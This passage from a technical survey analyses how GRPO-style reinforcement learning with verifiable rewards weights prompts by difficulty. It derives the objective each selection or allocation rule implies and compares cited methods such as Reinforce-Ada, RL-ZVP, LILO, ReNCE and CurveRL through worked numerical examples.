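*Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) aims only to reduce gradient noise. It predicts each prompt's pass rate and divides a fixed budget of answers to minimise the gradient's total variance. An appendix to *Reinforce-Ada* works out which prompts such a rule favours, assuming that gradients have similar lengths across prompts. The best number of answers is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for expected reward and to $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for its logarithm. If the two example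 prompts share 16 answers, the hard one gets 5 under expected reward and 13 under the logarithm. When the objective is expected reward, reducing noise is therefore by itself a reason to give hard prompts fewer answers than middling ones.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation complicates this because it makes a prompt's effective weight depend on group size. With 64 answers for the hard prompt and 8 for the other, the hard prompt contributes 0.44 times as much as the other if each group has equal weight, and 3.6 times as much if each answer has equal weight.

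Li, Chen and colleagues treat allocation as a knapsack problem, in which items of different value and size are chosen to fit a limited space. They score each possible number of answers to a prompt by the chance of getting both right and wrong answers, times $p(1-p)^2$, which approximates how much one update would raise the pass rate and peaks at a pass rate of one third. The pass rates come from the previous epoch, and a prompt can receive from 2 to 128 answers.

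If two prompts with pass rates of 0.95 and 0.05 share 16 answers, this rule would give 2 to the easy prompt and 14 to the hard one. Compared with an even split, the hard prompt's chance of a mixed group rises from 34% to 51%, while the easy prompt's falls from 34% to under 10%. The expected number of mixed groups falls slightly, so in this case the rule only moves training from the easy prompt to the hard one.

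Li, Chen and colleagues report that the proportion of answers with a non-zero gradient rose by 20–40% across a whole dataset, and that scores on mathematics benchmarks rose by 2 to 4 points on average. Matching those gains with groups of equal size would take about twice the computation. They write the GRPO gradient as a plain sum over answers. If their system keeps that form when group sizes differ, the hardest problems, some of which received 93 answers, also gained much more weight in each update.

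Other methods do not fix the allocation in advance. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) learns a policy that decides after each answer which prompt to sample next. In its illustration, sampling stops for two prompts after each has produced one correct and one incorrect answer, which leaves five and seven answers for two other prompts. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses a prompt's history to adjust the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are. A higher temperature can produce mixed results where a group would otherwise be all correct or all incorrect, but the answers then come from a different distribution than the one whose pass rate appears in the objective.

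The strongest variant of *Reinforce-Ada* in most of its tests samples up to 32 answers per prompt and stops early once it has enough right and wrong ones. It then trains on only four, two right and two wrong where possible, and uses the pass rate $\hat p$ among all the sampled answers as the baseline. Choosing equal numbers itself reweights the prompts. Right answers make up half the training group instead of a fraction $p$, so if sampling always finds enough of both, the expected gradient is

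$$\frac12(1-p)\frac{\nabla p}{p}+\frac12\,p\,\frac{\nabla p}{1-p}=\Big(\frac{1}{2p(1-p)}-1\Big)\nabla p,$$

which is the gradient of $\tfrac12\log\frac{p}{1-p}-p$. This objective favours nearly solved prompts as well as hard ones, which fits the variant's good result on the easy prompts in the table above. In the two-prompt example the hard prompt contributes 1.8 times as much as the other, close to the logarithm's 1.9.

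The algorithm listing in *Reinforce-Ada* stops here, but the paper's text multiplies the gradient by a further $1/\hat p$. This is meant to restore a weight that, according to the paper, selecting four answers removes. With both factors, the ratio would be 18.

On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, this variant reached an average accuracy of 47.6%, compared with 45.3% for GRPO with groups of four, 45.9% for DAPO and 47.3% for GRPO with groups of 16. Each step took 290 seconds, compared with 102 for GRPO with groups of four. The variant changes both the number of answers and the weight of each prompt, so the comparison does not show which change helped.

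A rare right answer may also be a poor example to learn from. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) splits the pass rate into right answers the model reached by reasoning and those it reached another way, such as by guessing among a few candidates. If a model solves a problem by reasoning 2% of the time and otherwise guesses right 5% of the time, 71% of its right answers are guesses. In a group of 16, a lone right answer has an advantage of 3.87 however the model reached it. Rules that search for rare successes and give them extra weight are the most exposed to this problem.

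### Amplifying rare right answers

The remedy that Gan and colleagues propose, described earlier, leaves sampling alone and doubles the advantages of right answers on hard prompts. They also tested other values of the multiplier $\lambda$ with groups of 16, and found that the benefit has a peak:

| $\lambda$ | Average accuracy, Qwen3-4B | Average accuracy, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (DAPO) | 34.6% | 41.5% |
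| 1.5 | 39.0% | 44.9% |
| 2 | 39.6% | 46.9% |
| 2.5 | 36.3% | 44.5% |

According to Gan and colleagues, the smaller model declines more sharply when the constant is 2.5 because it has fewer right answers on hard prompts, which makes it more sensitive to strong amplification. The constant also makes the average update larger, and the test does not separate that effect from the effect of the extra weight on hard prompts.

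The next table puts these remedies on one scale, using the two-prompt example, the simplified model and groups of eight unless stated otherwise.

| Method | Hard prompt's contribution relative to the other |
|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.19 |
| GRPO, with or without dynamic sampling | 0.25 |
| Right answers amplified with $\lambda=2$ | 0.42 |
| 64 answers for the hard prompt, each group counted once | 0.44 |
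| Redrawing from the same prompt until a group is mixed | 0.75 |
| Equal numbers of right and wrong answers | 1.8 |
| Logarithm of the pass rate | 1.9 |
| 64 answers for the hard prompt, each answer counted once | 3.6 |

### Advantages for unanimous groups

Instead of avoiding unanimous groups, a recipe can give them a non-zero advantage. Suppose every answer in an all-right group gets advantage $a$ and every answer in an all-wrong group gets $-b$. By the same averages of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ that gave the effective prompt weight, these groups add

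$$p^G a\,\frac{\nabla p}{p}+(1-p)^G b\,\frac{\nabla p}{1-p}=\big(a\,p^{G-1}+b\,(1-p)^{G-1}\big)\nabla p$$

to the expected gradient. On average, then, they push towards a higher pass rate, even though no single group contains a contrast. The added weight is largest for very hard and very easy prompts. With $a=b=1$ and groups of eight, the hard prompt's relative contribution in the two-prompt example rises from 0.25 to 0.32. If the model can never solve a prompt, $\nabla p$ is zero and the extra advantages add only noise.

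In RL-ZVP, Le and colleagues vary the advantage from token to token using the entropy $H$ of the model's choice at each token, which is high where several continuations are likely. When every answer in a group is right, each token gets advantage $\alpha H$, so the update concentrates on points where the reasoning could have branched. When every answer is wrong, each token gets $-\alpha(H_{\max}-H)$, where $H_{\max}$ is the highest entropy in that answer. This penalises uncertain tokens least, to leave the model free to try other routes from those points. Mixed groups keep their usual GRPO advantages.

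Le and colleagues trained two models and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks, averaging accuracy over eight answers per question. For Qwen3-8B, mean accuracy was 49.9% with GRPO and 55.1% with RL-ZVP. Dynamic sampling reached 49.6% after the same number of updates, but generated 5.3 times as many answers. For Qwen3-1.7B, mean accuracy was 31.1% with GRPO, 33.9% with RL-ZVP and 32.9% with dynamic sampling.

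Lee and colleagues retested RL-ZVP by adding it to their own GRPO pipeline and training Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters. Scores rose by only 0.1 to 0.3 points across text, image and video benchmarks. The two results do not contradict each other, because this pipeline already stores difficult questions and samples them again, and the models and tasks differ. But the smaller gains make it doubtful that a gain of five points is typical.

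*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) tests the simplest version, which gives right answers +1 and wrong answers −1 in every group. With small groups and a limited training budget, this version reached 73.8% accuracy, 45.4 points more than a variant of GRPO that only subtracts the group mean. The paper attributes the gap to mean subtraction, which removes the gradient from unanimous groups.

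That explanation needs a qualification, because subtracting the mean doesn't reduce any prompt's share of the average update. Fixed advantages of ±1 give an expected gradient of $2\nabla p$, and subtracting the mean gives $\frac{G-1}{G}\nabla p$, so both follow the gradient of expected reward up to a constant factor. The methods differ in step size, by a factor of four for groups of two, and in noise. The noise matters here because 57.5% of the prompts had a pass rate of zero. On those prompts, fixed advantages push down whichever wrong answers the model samples, which may have helped it explore. The paper also found that larger groups recovered much of the lost signal without any change to the advantages.

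*Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes how a team at the online retailer Shopee combined several of these remedies to train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. The team judged that discarding answers would be too wasteful at that scale. After removing problems that smaller models solved consistently, it sampled more answers per prompt, which cut the share of unanimous groups by 17%. It also added penalties for length and repetition to the reward, and used RL-ZVP for the roughly 5% of groups whose rewards were still identical.

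The penalties have a side effect if the recipe divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight answers to a problem are wrong and one of them loses 0.01 for being too long. The division cancels the size of the penalty, so the long answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each, the same as if those seven had been right.

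## Fourth view: selecting prompts by difficulty is choosing a different objective

Several of the remedies for hard prompts changed how much each prompt counts in the update. A selection rule does the same whenever it discards groups that have a reward gradient. *Prompts Live on an Arc* states the general result that every rule for sampling prompts defines an objective. Dynamic sampling is the neutral case because the groups it discards have no reward gradient.

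### From a selection rule to an objective

Suppose a recipe includes a prompt with probability $s(p)$, which depends on the prompt's current pass rate and which the recipe fixes before the model answers. A group from that prompt has an expected gradient of $w_G(p)\nabla p$, where $w_G(p)$ is GRPO's own effective prompt weight. On average, the prompt therefore contributes $s(p)\,w_G(p)\,\nabla p$. Now define a function with exactly that slope:

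$$F(p)=\int_0^p s(u)\,w_G(u)\,du.$$

By the chain rule, $\nabla F(p)=s(p)\,w_G(p)\,\nabla p$. Adding up over prompts gives

$$\sum_x d_0(x)\,s(p_x)\,w_G(p_x)\,\nabla p_x=\nabla\sum_x d_0(x)\,F(p_x).$$

The recipe performs gradient ascent on the average of $F(p)$. If it keeps the batch size constant, the update is multiplied by one over the average selection probability, which changes only the step size. The identity holds even when prompts share parameters, as they do in a real network.

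Selection multiplies each prompt's gradient by $s(p)$, not its objective, because the algorithm never differentiates the selection probability. Without the division, GRPO's objective is expected reward. If prompts are selected in proportion to $p(1-p)$, the objective becomes $p^2/2-p^3/3$, which rises all the way to a pass rate of 1. Multiplying the old objective by $s(p)$ would instead give $p^2(1-p)$, which falls once the pass rate exceeds two-thirds. Selection of this kind changes how much a gain on one prompt is worth compared with a gain on another, but it never rewards a lower pass rate.

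With the division and very large groups, GRPO's own weight is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and the integral has a closed form for three common rules:

| Selection probability | Slope of $F$ | $F(p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Same for every prompt | $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ |
| Proportional to $p(1-p)$ | $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | $\tfrac14\big[\arcsin\sqrt p-(1-2p)\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\big]$ |
| 1 from 0.2 to 0.8, otherwise 0 | $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ inside the band, 0 outside | 0 below 0.2, then $2\arcsin\sqrt p-0.927$, and 1.287 above 0.8 |

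The next table shows how much each objective rewards improvement at different pass rates. It divides the total gain from raising a prompt's pass rate from 0 to 1 into three stretches.

| Objective | From 0 to 0.2 | From 0.2 to 0.8 | From 0.8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| GRPO, uniform sampling | 29.5% | 41.0% | 29.5% |
| GRPO, selection by $p(1-p)$ | 14.2% | 71.5% | 14.2% |
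| GRPO, selection by $1-p$ | 55.0% | 41.0% | 4.1% |
| GRPO, exact band from 0.2 to 0.8 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GRPO, same band, pass rate estimated from eight earlier answers | 9.8% | 80.4% | 9.8% |

Under the exact band, raising a prompt's pass rate from 0.02 to 0.19, or from 0.81 to 1, gains nothing. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) mentions selection by $1-p$ as the Kimi team's sampling rule. Under this rule, more than half of the value lies in the first fifth of the pass-rate range.

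Papers describe GRPO's own weighting in opposite terms. Heckel and colleagues say that GRPO plays down very easy and very hard prompts, while Hernandez, Koo and colleagues (2026), in *SoftmaxGRPO*, say that it puts too much weight on prompts the model has nearly solved. The descriptions differ because the weight depends on which quantity it multiplies. GRPO multiplies the pass-rate gradient $\nabla p$ by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. But $\nabla p$ is itself $p(1-p)$ times the difference between the average gradients of right and wrong answers, so the factor on that difference is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which peaks at $p = 0.5$. Only the factor on $\nabla p$, $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, shows what the algorithm is maximising.

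### When the pass rate is an estimate

In practice, a recipe has to estimate each prompt's pass rate. Suppose it uses eight earlier answers and keeps prompts whose estimated rate is between 0.2 and 0.8, meaning two to six right answers. It then keeps a prompt 93% of the time if the true pass rate is 0.5, half the time if it is 0.2, and about 6% of the time if it is 0.05. These probabilities replace $s(p)$, so the band's sharp edges become gradual slopes and pass rates outside the band regain some value, as the last row of the table shows.

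Selection by $p(1-p)$ is more robust to this kind of error. If $\hat p$ is the fraction of $n$ earlier answers that were correct, the expected value of $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ is $\frac{n-1}{n}p(1-p)$. The noise reduces every prompt's chance of selection by the same factor, so it doesn't change the objective.

Old estimates cause a different error, usually understating the pass rate because the model has since improved. *Prompts Live on an Arc* works through a case in which the log-odds of a right answer rise by 0.01 per update and 66 updates pass between visits to a prompt. If the pass rate was 0.5 at the last visit, it is about 0.66 by the next. In the paper's experiments, two selectors that used past results to target a pass rate of 0.5 drifted towards fairly easy prompts, with true pass rates of 0.75 to 0.8.

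Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Normalization*, avoid old records by learning a function that predicts the current pass rate as training proceeds, and choose the prompts with predictions closest to 0.5. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) analyses a weakness of such predictors. If a predictor cannot distinguish two questions, it gives both the average of their pass rates. For example, the model might always solve half of a set of similar-looking questions and never solve the other half. A predictor that cannot distinguish them gives them all 0.5, so the recipe prioritises them even though every group is unanimous. The average reward in the training log would also be close to 0.5, which would look healthy.

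When prompts are selected by rank, there is generally no single $F$ for the whole run. In *LILO*, Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) draw four times as many questions as they need, let the model attempt each one eight times, and keep the quarter with the highest $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, which they call learnability. The cutoff therefore depends on the other questions in the pool. At any one step the rule acts much like a band, but the edges of the band move as the model improves.

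### Selecting on the answers used for training

In their larger runs, Foster and colleagues draw fresh answers to the questions they have selected. In the smaller ones, they train on the same eight answers that they used for the selection, which saves computation but changes the calculation. *Prompts Live on an Arc* gives the rule for this case. If a recipe keeps a group with $k$ right answers with probability $a(k)$, the effective prompt weight becomes

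$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[a(k)\sqrt{k(G-k)}\big]}{G\,p(1-p)}.$$

For right-or-wrong rewards, the expected gradient for each prompt still points along $\nabla p$, because once $k$ is known, the right and wrong answers in a group are ordinary draws from the model's right and wrong answers, respectively.

Filtering by difficulty changes the proportion of right answers the model sees for a prompt. Suppose a prompt has a pass rate of 0.05 and the filter keeps only groups with two to six right answers out of eight. In the groups it keeps, 26% of the answers are right on average, compared with 5% before filtering. The filter discards 96% of the wrong answers. It also discards 70% of the right ones, because most of them are the only right answer in their group.

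The table below is for the two equally common prompts from earlier, with pass rates of 0.5 and 0.05, under the simplified model with groups of eight.

| Selection rule | Hard prompt's contribution relative to the other |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25 |
| Proportional to $p(1-p)$ | 0.05 |
| Band, true pass rate | 0 |
| Band, eight earlier answers | 0.02 |
| Band, the same eight answers | 0.06 |
| At most half right, the same eight answers | 0.39 |

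The two estimated bands admit the hard prompt equally often. But a band applied to the training answers keeps only mixed groups, while if training uses fresh answers after selection, two-thirds of the prompt's groups are unanimous.

The last row is the rule that Zhang and Stratos (2026) use in *ReNCE*. *ReNCE* replaces advantages with a contrastive loss, which raises the probability of each right answer relative to the wrong answers in its group. It keeps a prompt only if at least one answer is right and at most half are. With GRPO's advantages, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.9 would have about 1% of its usual weight under this rule, since it would be kept only when the model did unusually badly on it.

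ReNCE's own loss weights groups differently. At the first update on a batch, if all the wrong answers have the same format, it gives a group with one right answer 1.5 times the weight of a group with seven. The hard prompt's relative contribution is 0.37 when all mixed groups are kept and 0.55 under the stricter rule. Zhang and Stratos found that the stricter rule raised ReNCE's average score by about four points but made almost no difference to DAPO. They suggest that groups with mostly right answers give a contrastive loss little to contrast and may add noise. If so, the benefit comes from a weakness of this loss and is not a general reason to prefer hard prompts.

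ReNCE also permanently removes a prompt once more than 80% of its answers are right, which means seven or eight in a group of eight. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.7 has a 26% chance of removal at each visit. The published algorithm counts every answer with the highest reward in its group as right, and a wrong answer in the correct format gets a reward of 0.1. Read literally, the algorithm would permanently remove a prompt as mastered if all eight answers were wrong but correctly formatted.

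Partial credit of this kind also limits the formula for $F$, because the formula needs a single number for each prompt. Hernandez and colleagues prove that their own method, which computes advantages with a softmax over rewards, has an exact objective for right-or-wrong rewards at any group size. With three reward levels and groups of two, the method generally has no exact objective. If probability is shifted among the three levels and the updates are added up along the way, the total depends on the order of the shifts, so the updates can't be the gradient of any function. Heckel and colleagues note the same limit for GRPO. With such rewards, one can still ask which prompts a filter favours, but training may not be maximising any function.

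### Reasons to select by difficulty

*Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* offers a theoretical reason to prefer pass rates near 0.5. It measures how much a prompt can teach by the KL divergence between the initial policy and the optimal policy $\pi^*$ of the KL-penalised objective. For an initial pass rate $p$, this distance is

$$D(p)=\log\big(1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}\big)-\frac p\beta,$$

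and the paper claims that it is always at least $p(1-p)/(2\beta^2)$, a bound that peaks at 0.5.

The claim is false. At $p=0.5$ and $\beta=1$, the distance is 0.120, below the supposed lower bound of 0.125. At $\beta=0.1$, the distance is 4.3 and the bound is 12.5. The expression is the first term of a series in $1/\beta$, and a more general derivation in the same paper includes an error term that the version for right-or-wrong rewards leaves out. The approximation is good only when $\beta$ is large, and the values used in practice are small. When $\beta$ is small, the distance peaks at a pass rate of roughly $\beta$, so hard prompts score highest on the paper's measure of how much a model can learn from a prompt. At $\beta=0.1$, the distance is 6.7 for a pass rate of 0.1, compared with 4.3 for a pass rate of 0.5.

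*LearnAlign* (2025), which scores training data by $p(1-p)$, relies partly on this bound. It also calls $p(1-p)$ the unique smooth, symmetric function that peaks at intermediate difficulty, vanishes at a pass rate of 1 and agrees with measures based on Fisher information. But $p^2(1-p)^2$ is also smooth and symmetric, with the same peak and the same zero at a pass rate of 1. The Fisher information in one answer is $p(1-p)$ when the parameter is the log-odds of success, but $1/(p(1-p))$ when it is the pass rate.

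The argument in *LILO* is sounder. Foster and colleagues show that, under some assumptions about the gradients, the squared length of the expected-reward gradient is at most $p(1-p)$ times a factor that depends on the model. A prompt with very low learnability therefore cannot produce much progress in one step, though a prompt with high learnability may not either. The bound no longer depends on $p$ if the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does. Foster and colleagues point this out, and add that several attempts to replicate DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-Zero worked much better without the division.

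Bay and Yearick's simplified model supports the argument more directly. A small GRPO step on one prompt raises its pass rate in proportion to $w_G(p)\,p^2(1-p)^2$. For groups of eight, a step on the prompt with a pass rate of 0.5 gains 21 times as much expected reward as an equal step on the prompt with a pass rate of 0.05. Someone who cares only about the stated objective therefore has a reason to train on middling prompts first. However, this comparison covers only the next step. The hard prompt's pass rate would improve faster once it had risen, and a rule that always takes the largest immediate gain may never raise it that far.

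Heckel and colleagues argue for the opposite preference, favouring hard prompts. They compared weightings that do this with the usual ones on two base models that could at first solve almost none of the tasks. On arithmetic puzzles, the usual weightings levelled off at an accuracy of about 0.74, while two that favoured hard prompts reached about 0.80. Many hard prompts remained late in the run, and the usual weightings gave them little influence. The score was plain accuracy on test problems, so in this case training on a different objective led to higher expected reward. The choice of weighting made no notable difference for models that had already learned to reason from worked examples and began at an accuracy of 0.3 or 0.4.

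Some of these weightings also learn from groups in which every answer is wrong, so the comparison does not isolate the preference for hard prompts. A team may still improve the stated objective faster by optimising a different one for a while. Experiments with band filters offer some support for this, but their gains are hard to separate from noise. In *Online Difficulty Filtering*, the best band beat plain GRPO by 3.8 points on average, while three rules that removed only unanimous groups scored between 2.1 points below plain GRPO and 1.0 above it.

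### Choosing what to value

If every selection rule defines an objective, one could choose the objective first and derive the rule from it, as Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) propose in *CurveRL*. Their utility $U$ can be any function of the pass rates on all prompts. The right weight for a prompt is the derivative of $U$ with respect to that prompt's pass rate, or how fast $U$ rises as the model improves on that prompt alone. If $U$ is the average pass rate, every weight is 1. If $U$ is the average logarithm of the pass rate, a prompt with pass rate $p$ gets weight $1/p$.

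The framework derives weights from a utility, but the user has to choose the utility. Sun and colleagues note that no utility is best for every purpose and that the choice reflects an attitude to risk. In one of their examples, $U$ is the variance of pass rates across prompts, a utility nobody would want. The optimal weight for a prompt is then twice the difference between its pass rate and the average. Every prompt below the average gets a negative weight, so training would make the model worse at it.

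A more useful family in *CurveRL* has a dial $\eta$ that moves from expected reward to the logarithm:

$$U_\eta=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d_0}\Big[\tfrac1\eta\log\big(1-p+p\,e^{\eta}\big)\Big].$$

In the two-prompt example, the hard prompt contributes 0.19 times as much as the other when $\eta$ is close to zero, 0.33 times at $\eta=1$ and 1.9 times at $\eta=10$.

The method that Sun and colleagues recommend scores a pass rate by the log of its rank, where rank is the share of pass rates at or below it in a record of mixed groups from the last ten steps. It weights each prompt by the density of that record at the prompt's pass rate, divided by the rank. This favours prompts that rank low and have pass rates close to many others in the record. However, the record changes as the model does. If it matched the current pass rates exactly, the average log-rank would be −1 however good the model was, as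 Sun and colleagues recognise when they warn against an exact match. Each update has a clear objective, but the utility cannot measure progress over the run.

*Prompts Live on an Arc* uses the prompt sampler to choose an objective. It measures pass rates by $\psi=\arcsin\sqrt p$, the scale on which large-group GRPO gives equal gains equal weight. The probability of sampling a prompt falls off like a bell curve on both sides of a target on this scale. The resulting $F$ is approximately a smooth step, so GRPO roughly maximises the number of prompts whose pass rate exceeds the target.

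The position of the target expresses a preference between coverage and reliability. Coverage is the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right, or pass@k, and a target pass rate of $1/(2k)$ corresponds to it. Reliability is the chance that all $k$ are right, and its targets lie symmetrically above 0.5. The paper trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the target held at different points:

| Target pass rate | Corresponding goal | Accuracy of a single answer | At least one right in 16 |
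|---|---|---|---|
| 0.875 | All of 4 right | 44.6% | 64.9% |
| 0.5 | A single answer right | 46.3% | 67.6% |
| 0.25 | At least one of 2 right | 46.3% | 69.3% |
| 0.125 | At least one of 4 right | 45.6% | 69.8% |
| 0.0625 | At least one of 8 right | 44.4% | 68.9% |

Lower targets improve coverage, as the theory predicts, until too many groups contain only wrong answers. There is no matching evidence that higher targets improve reliability. The target meant for reliability did worse than the target of 0.5 on both measures, and the table does not report how often all of several answers were right. The best single-answer accuracy, 46.9%, came from a version whose target moved from 0.5 to about 0.29 during training, so this run did not optimise one fixed objective either.

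### Keeping the original distribution

The case for fidelity to $d_0$ starts from the fact that a team assembling a dataset decides, at least roughly, how much each kind of problem should matter. Selection by pass rate makes that weighting depend partly on the current model's performance. Suppose four-fifths of a dataset consists of algebra problems that the model solves 90% of the time, and the rest of geometry problems that it solves half the time. An exact band from 0.2 to 0.8 trains on geometry alone, although algebra accounts for 44% of the model's errors.

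Training only on prompts within the band also gives no protection against forgetting the prompts above it. *MCPO* (2026) identifies drift on mastered prompts as a weakness of GRPO. It also criticises GRPO for giving prompts with mostly right answers less weight as their accuracy rises, even though they make up a large part of the training data. The weight here is on the difference between right and wrong answers. If weight is instead measured on the pass-rate gradient, large-group GRPO favours nearly solved prompts, so the criticism applies more strongly to selection rules that exclude them.

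A fixed distribution also provides a standard for comparing methods. Sun and colleagues observe that the usual optimality criteria for problems of this kind, such as regret, assume the distribution is fixed. If it changes with the model, guarantees based on those criteria no longer apply without modification.

A recipe can select prompts and still follow the original objective by using importance weights. If it includes a prompt with probability $s$, it multiplies that prompt's gradient by $1/s$, and the two factors cancel on average. When $s$ is based on an estimated pass rate $\hat p$, the correction works even if $\hat p$ is wrong, because it depends only on the probability actually used. However, $\hat p$ must come from answers not used in that gradient. The correction fails when $s = 0$. If a recipe selects prompts in proportion to $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, a prompt whose eight earlier answers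 were all wrong has no chance of selection, and a prompt with a pass rate of 0.05 gets eight wrong answers 66% of the time. Giving every prompt a small minimum probability would solve this.

The price is variance. Under selection by $p(1-p)$, a prompt at 0.01 appears a twenty-fifth as often as one at 0.5, and each of its groups has to count 25 times as much. The simplified model shows what this does to a whole batch. The average squared gradient of a group is $\frac{G-1}{G}p(1-p)$. With selection probability $s(p)$ and importance weights, the average over a batch becomes

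$$\frac{G-1}{G}\;\mathbb{E}_{d_0}\big[s(p)\big]\;\mathbb{E}_{d_0}\!\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{s(p)}\right].$$

For $s=p(1-p)$ the last factor is 1, so after correction, learnability selection is exactly as noisy as uniform sampling. Its whole benefit in this model therefore comes from changing the objective. The least noisy choice is $s$ proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Compared with uniform sampling, it lowers the average square by only 7.5% if pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and by 50% if half the prompts have a pass rate of 0.5 and the rest are at 0 or 1.

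Filters that use the training answers are harder to correct for. If the band were applied to the same eight answers used for training, the prompt with a pass rate of 0.05 would need a weight of 4.7 to recover its original contribution. Computing that weight requires the true pass rate, but estimating it from the surviving groups would give 0.26.

The update rules in *LILO*, *ReNCE* and *Online Difficulty Filtering* contain no importance weights. *Prompts Live on an Arc* makes a related correction in the sampler. If the loss omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, the paper divides its selection probabilities by a multiple of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ so that training still follows the intended objective.

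The same idea can restore expected reward as the objective under GRPO, without large weights on rare groups. Selecting prompts in proportion to $1/w_G(p)$ would cancel GRPO's weighting. For groups of eight, this means drawing the prompt with a pass rate of 0.05 three-quarters as often as the one at 0.5, a much milder preference than under any band filter or learnability rule.

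## Whether the optimum moves

The four views differ on where training would end if it ran indefinitely. Discarding groups leaves the optimum where it is if it only changes the step size, but may move it if it changes the objective. The outcome depends largely on whether improving the model on one prompt makes it worse on another.

### When prompts do not compete

As the first section explained, an expressive policy's optimum does not depend on the prompt weights, as long as they are positive and multiply both the reward and the KL penalty. The weights can even change at every step, because the same policy maximises every such weighted objective.

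Without a penalty, any increasing function of the pass rate is highest when the pass rate is 1, so Davis and Recht call the choice of function "superfluous" for a sufficiently expressive policy at its global maximum. They add that the choice may still affect the course of training, and that its effects are hard to predict when the corpus contains more than one question.

The argument does not hold if the weights apply to only one term. Discarding unanimous groups removes part of the KL penalty but none of the reward gradient, which is why the balance point in the earlier calculation moved from 0.706 to 0.713.

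It also fails if a weight is zero. If a recipe has no KL penalty and excludes a prompt once its pass rate reaches 0.9, nothing in the loss pushes that pass rate higher, so every policy whose pass rates are all at least 0.9 is a stationary point. The perfect policy is one of them, but training could also stop at an average of 90%. Setting a minimum pass rate causes a more serious problem. If the filter keeps only prompts whose true pass rate is between 0.2 and 0.8, an expressive policy never improves on a prompt that starts at 0.1, because only that prompt's own gradient could help and the filter always discards it.

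Measurement error makes zero weights rarer. If the recipe estimates each pass rate from eight fresh answers and keeps prompts with two to six right, it will keep a prompt with a true pass rate of 0.99 about once in 370 visits. Every prompt that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails then has a positive weight, so the optimum is back where it was before filtering, though progress towards it would be extremely slow. A permanently excluded prompt, however, is never sampled again, so it cannot regain a positive weight.

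### Two prompts that share a parameter

This example illustrates what can happen when prompts share parameters, but it does not model any particular network. Two equally common prompts share a single parameter $t$ between 0 and 1. Prompt A has pass rate $t$ and prompt B has pass rate $1-t^2$, so raising $t$ improves A's pass rate and lowers B's. There is no KL penalty.

Expected reward is $(t+1-t^2)/2$. Its derivative is $(1-2t)/2$, so the maximum is at $t=0.5$, where the model solves A half the time and B three-quarters of the time.

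GRPO with very large groups maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ instead. Setting the derivative of that average to zero gives

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{t(1-t)}}=\frac{2t}{\sqrt{(1-t^2)\,t^2}}=\frac{2}{\sqrt{1-t^2}}.$$

Squaring both sides and cancelling $1-t$ gives $1+t=4t$, so $t=1/3$. The arcsine gives extra weight to pass rates near 1, which favours B. The logarithm favours A, which has the lower pass rate at $t=0.5$, and is largest at $t=0.577$. With groups of eight, the effective prompt weights of A and B balance at about $t=0.44$.

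Dynamic sampling leaves that last balance point alone, because rescaling an average update of zero still gives zero.

Suppose the recipe follows the gradient of expected reward but excludes a prompt for as long as its pass rate is at least 0.7. Prompt B is excluded whenever $t$ is below $\sqrt{0.3}\approx0.548$, so only A is in training and $t$ rises. Just above 0.548, B returns to training, and the gradient for both prompts together pushes $t$ back down. Training therefore keeps $t$ at 0.548, where B's pass rate is 0.7. GRPO's weighting gives the same result, because its balance point is also below 0.548.

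With a threshold of 0.9, training under this reversible rule would still end at the optimum for expected reward. At that optimum, $t=0.5$, neither prompt is above the threshold, so the filter is inactive.

Permanent exclusion has a different effect. If training starts at $t=0.1$, B's pass rate is 0.99, so the recipe removes B on the first visit. Only A remains, and $t$ rises until A's pass rate also reaches the threshold. If the recipe removes easy prompts only once, before training, it never removes A, so $t$ rises to 1 and B's pass rate falls to 0.

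| Rule | Final $t$ | Prompt A | Prompt B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 62.5% |
| GRPO, groups of eight, with or without dynamic sampling | 0.44 | 44% | 81% | 62.3% |
| GRPO, very large groups | 0.333 | 33.3% | 88.9% | 61.1% |
| Logarithm of the pass rate | 0.577 | 57.7% | 66.7% | 62.2% |
| Exclusion while the pass rate is at least 0.7 | 0.548 | 54.8% | 70% | 62.4% |
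| Permanent exclusion at 0.7, starting from $t=0.1$ | 0.7 | 70% | 51% | 60.5% |
| Permanent exclusion at 0.9, starting from $t=0.1$ | 0.9 | 90% | 19% | 54.5% |
| Easy prompts removed once, starting from $t=0.1$ | 1 | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The starting average was also 54.5%, so permanent exclusion at 0.9 gains nothing overall, and removing easy prompts once leaves the model worse than it started. A higher threshold does more harm here, though it seems more cautious, because A trains for longer after B is removed. The example is deliberately harsh: every improvement on A worsens performance on B. If the two prompts helped each other, training on A would improve B too, and excluding B would do little harm.

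### Which weightings have an objective

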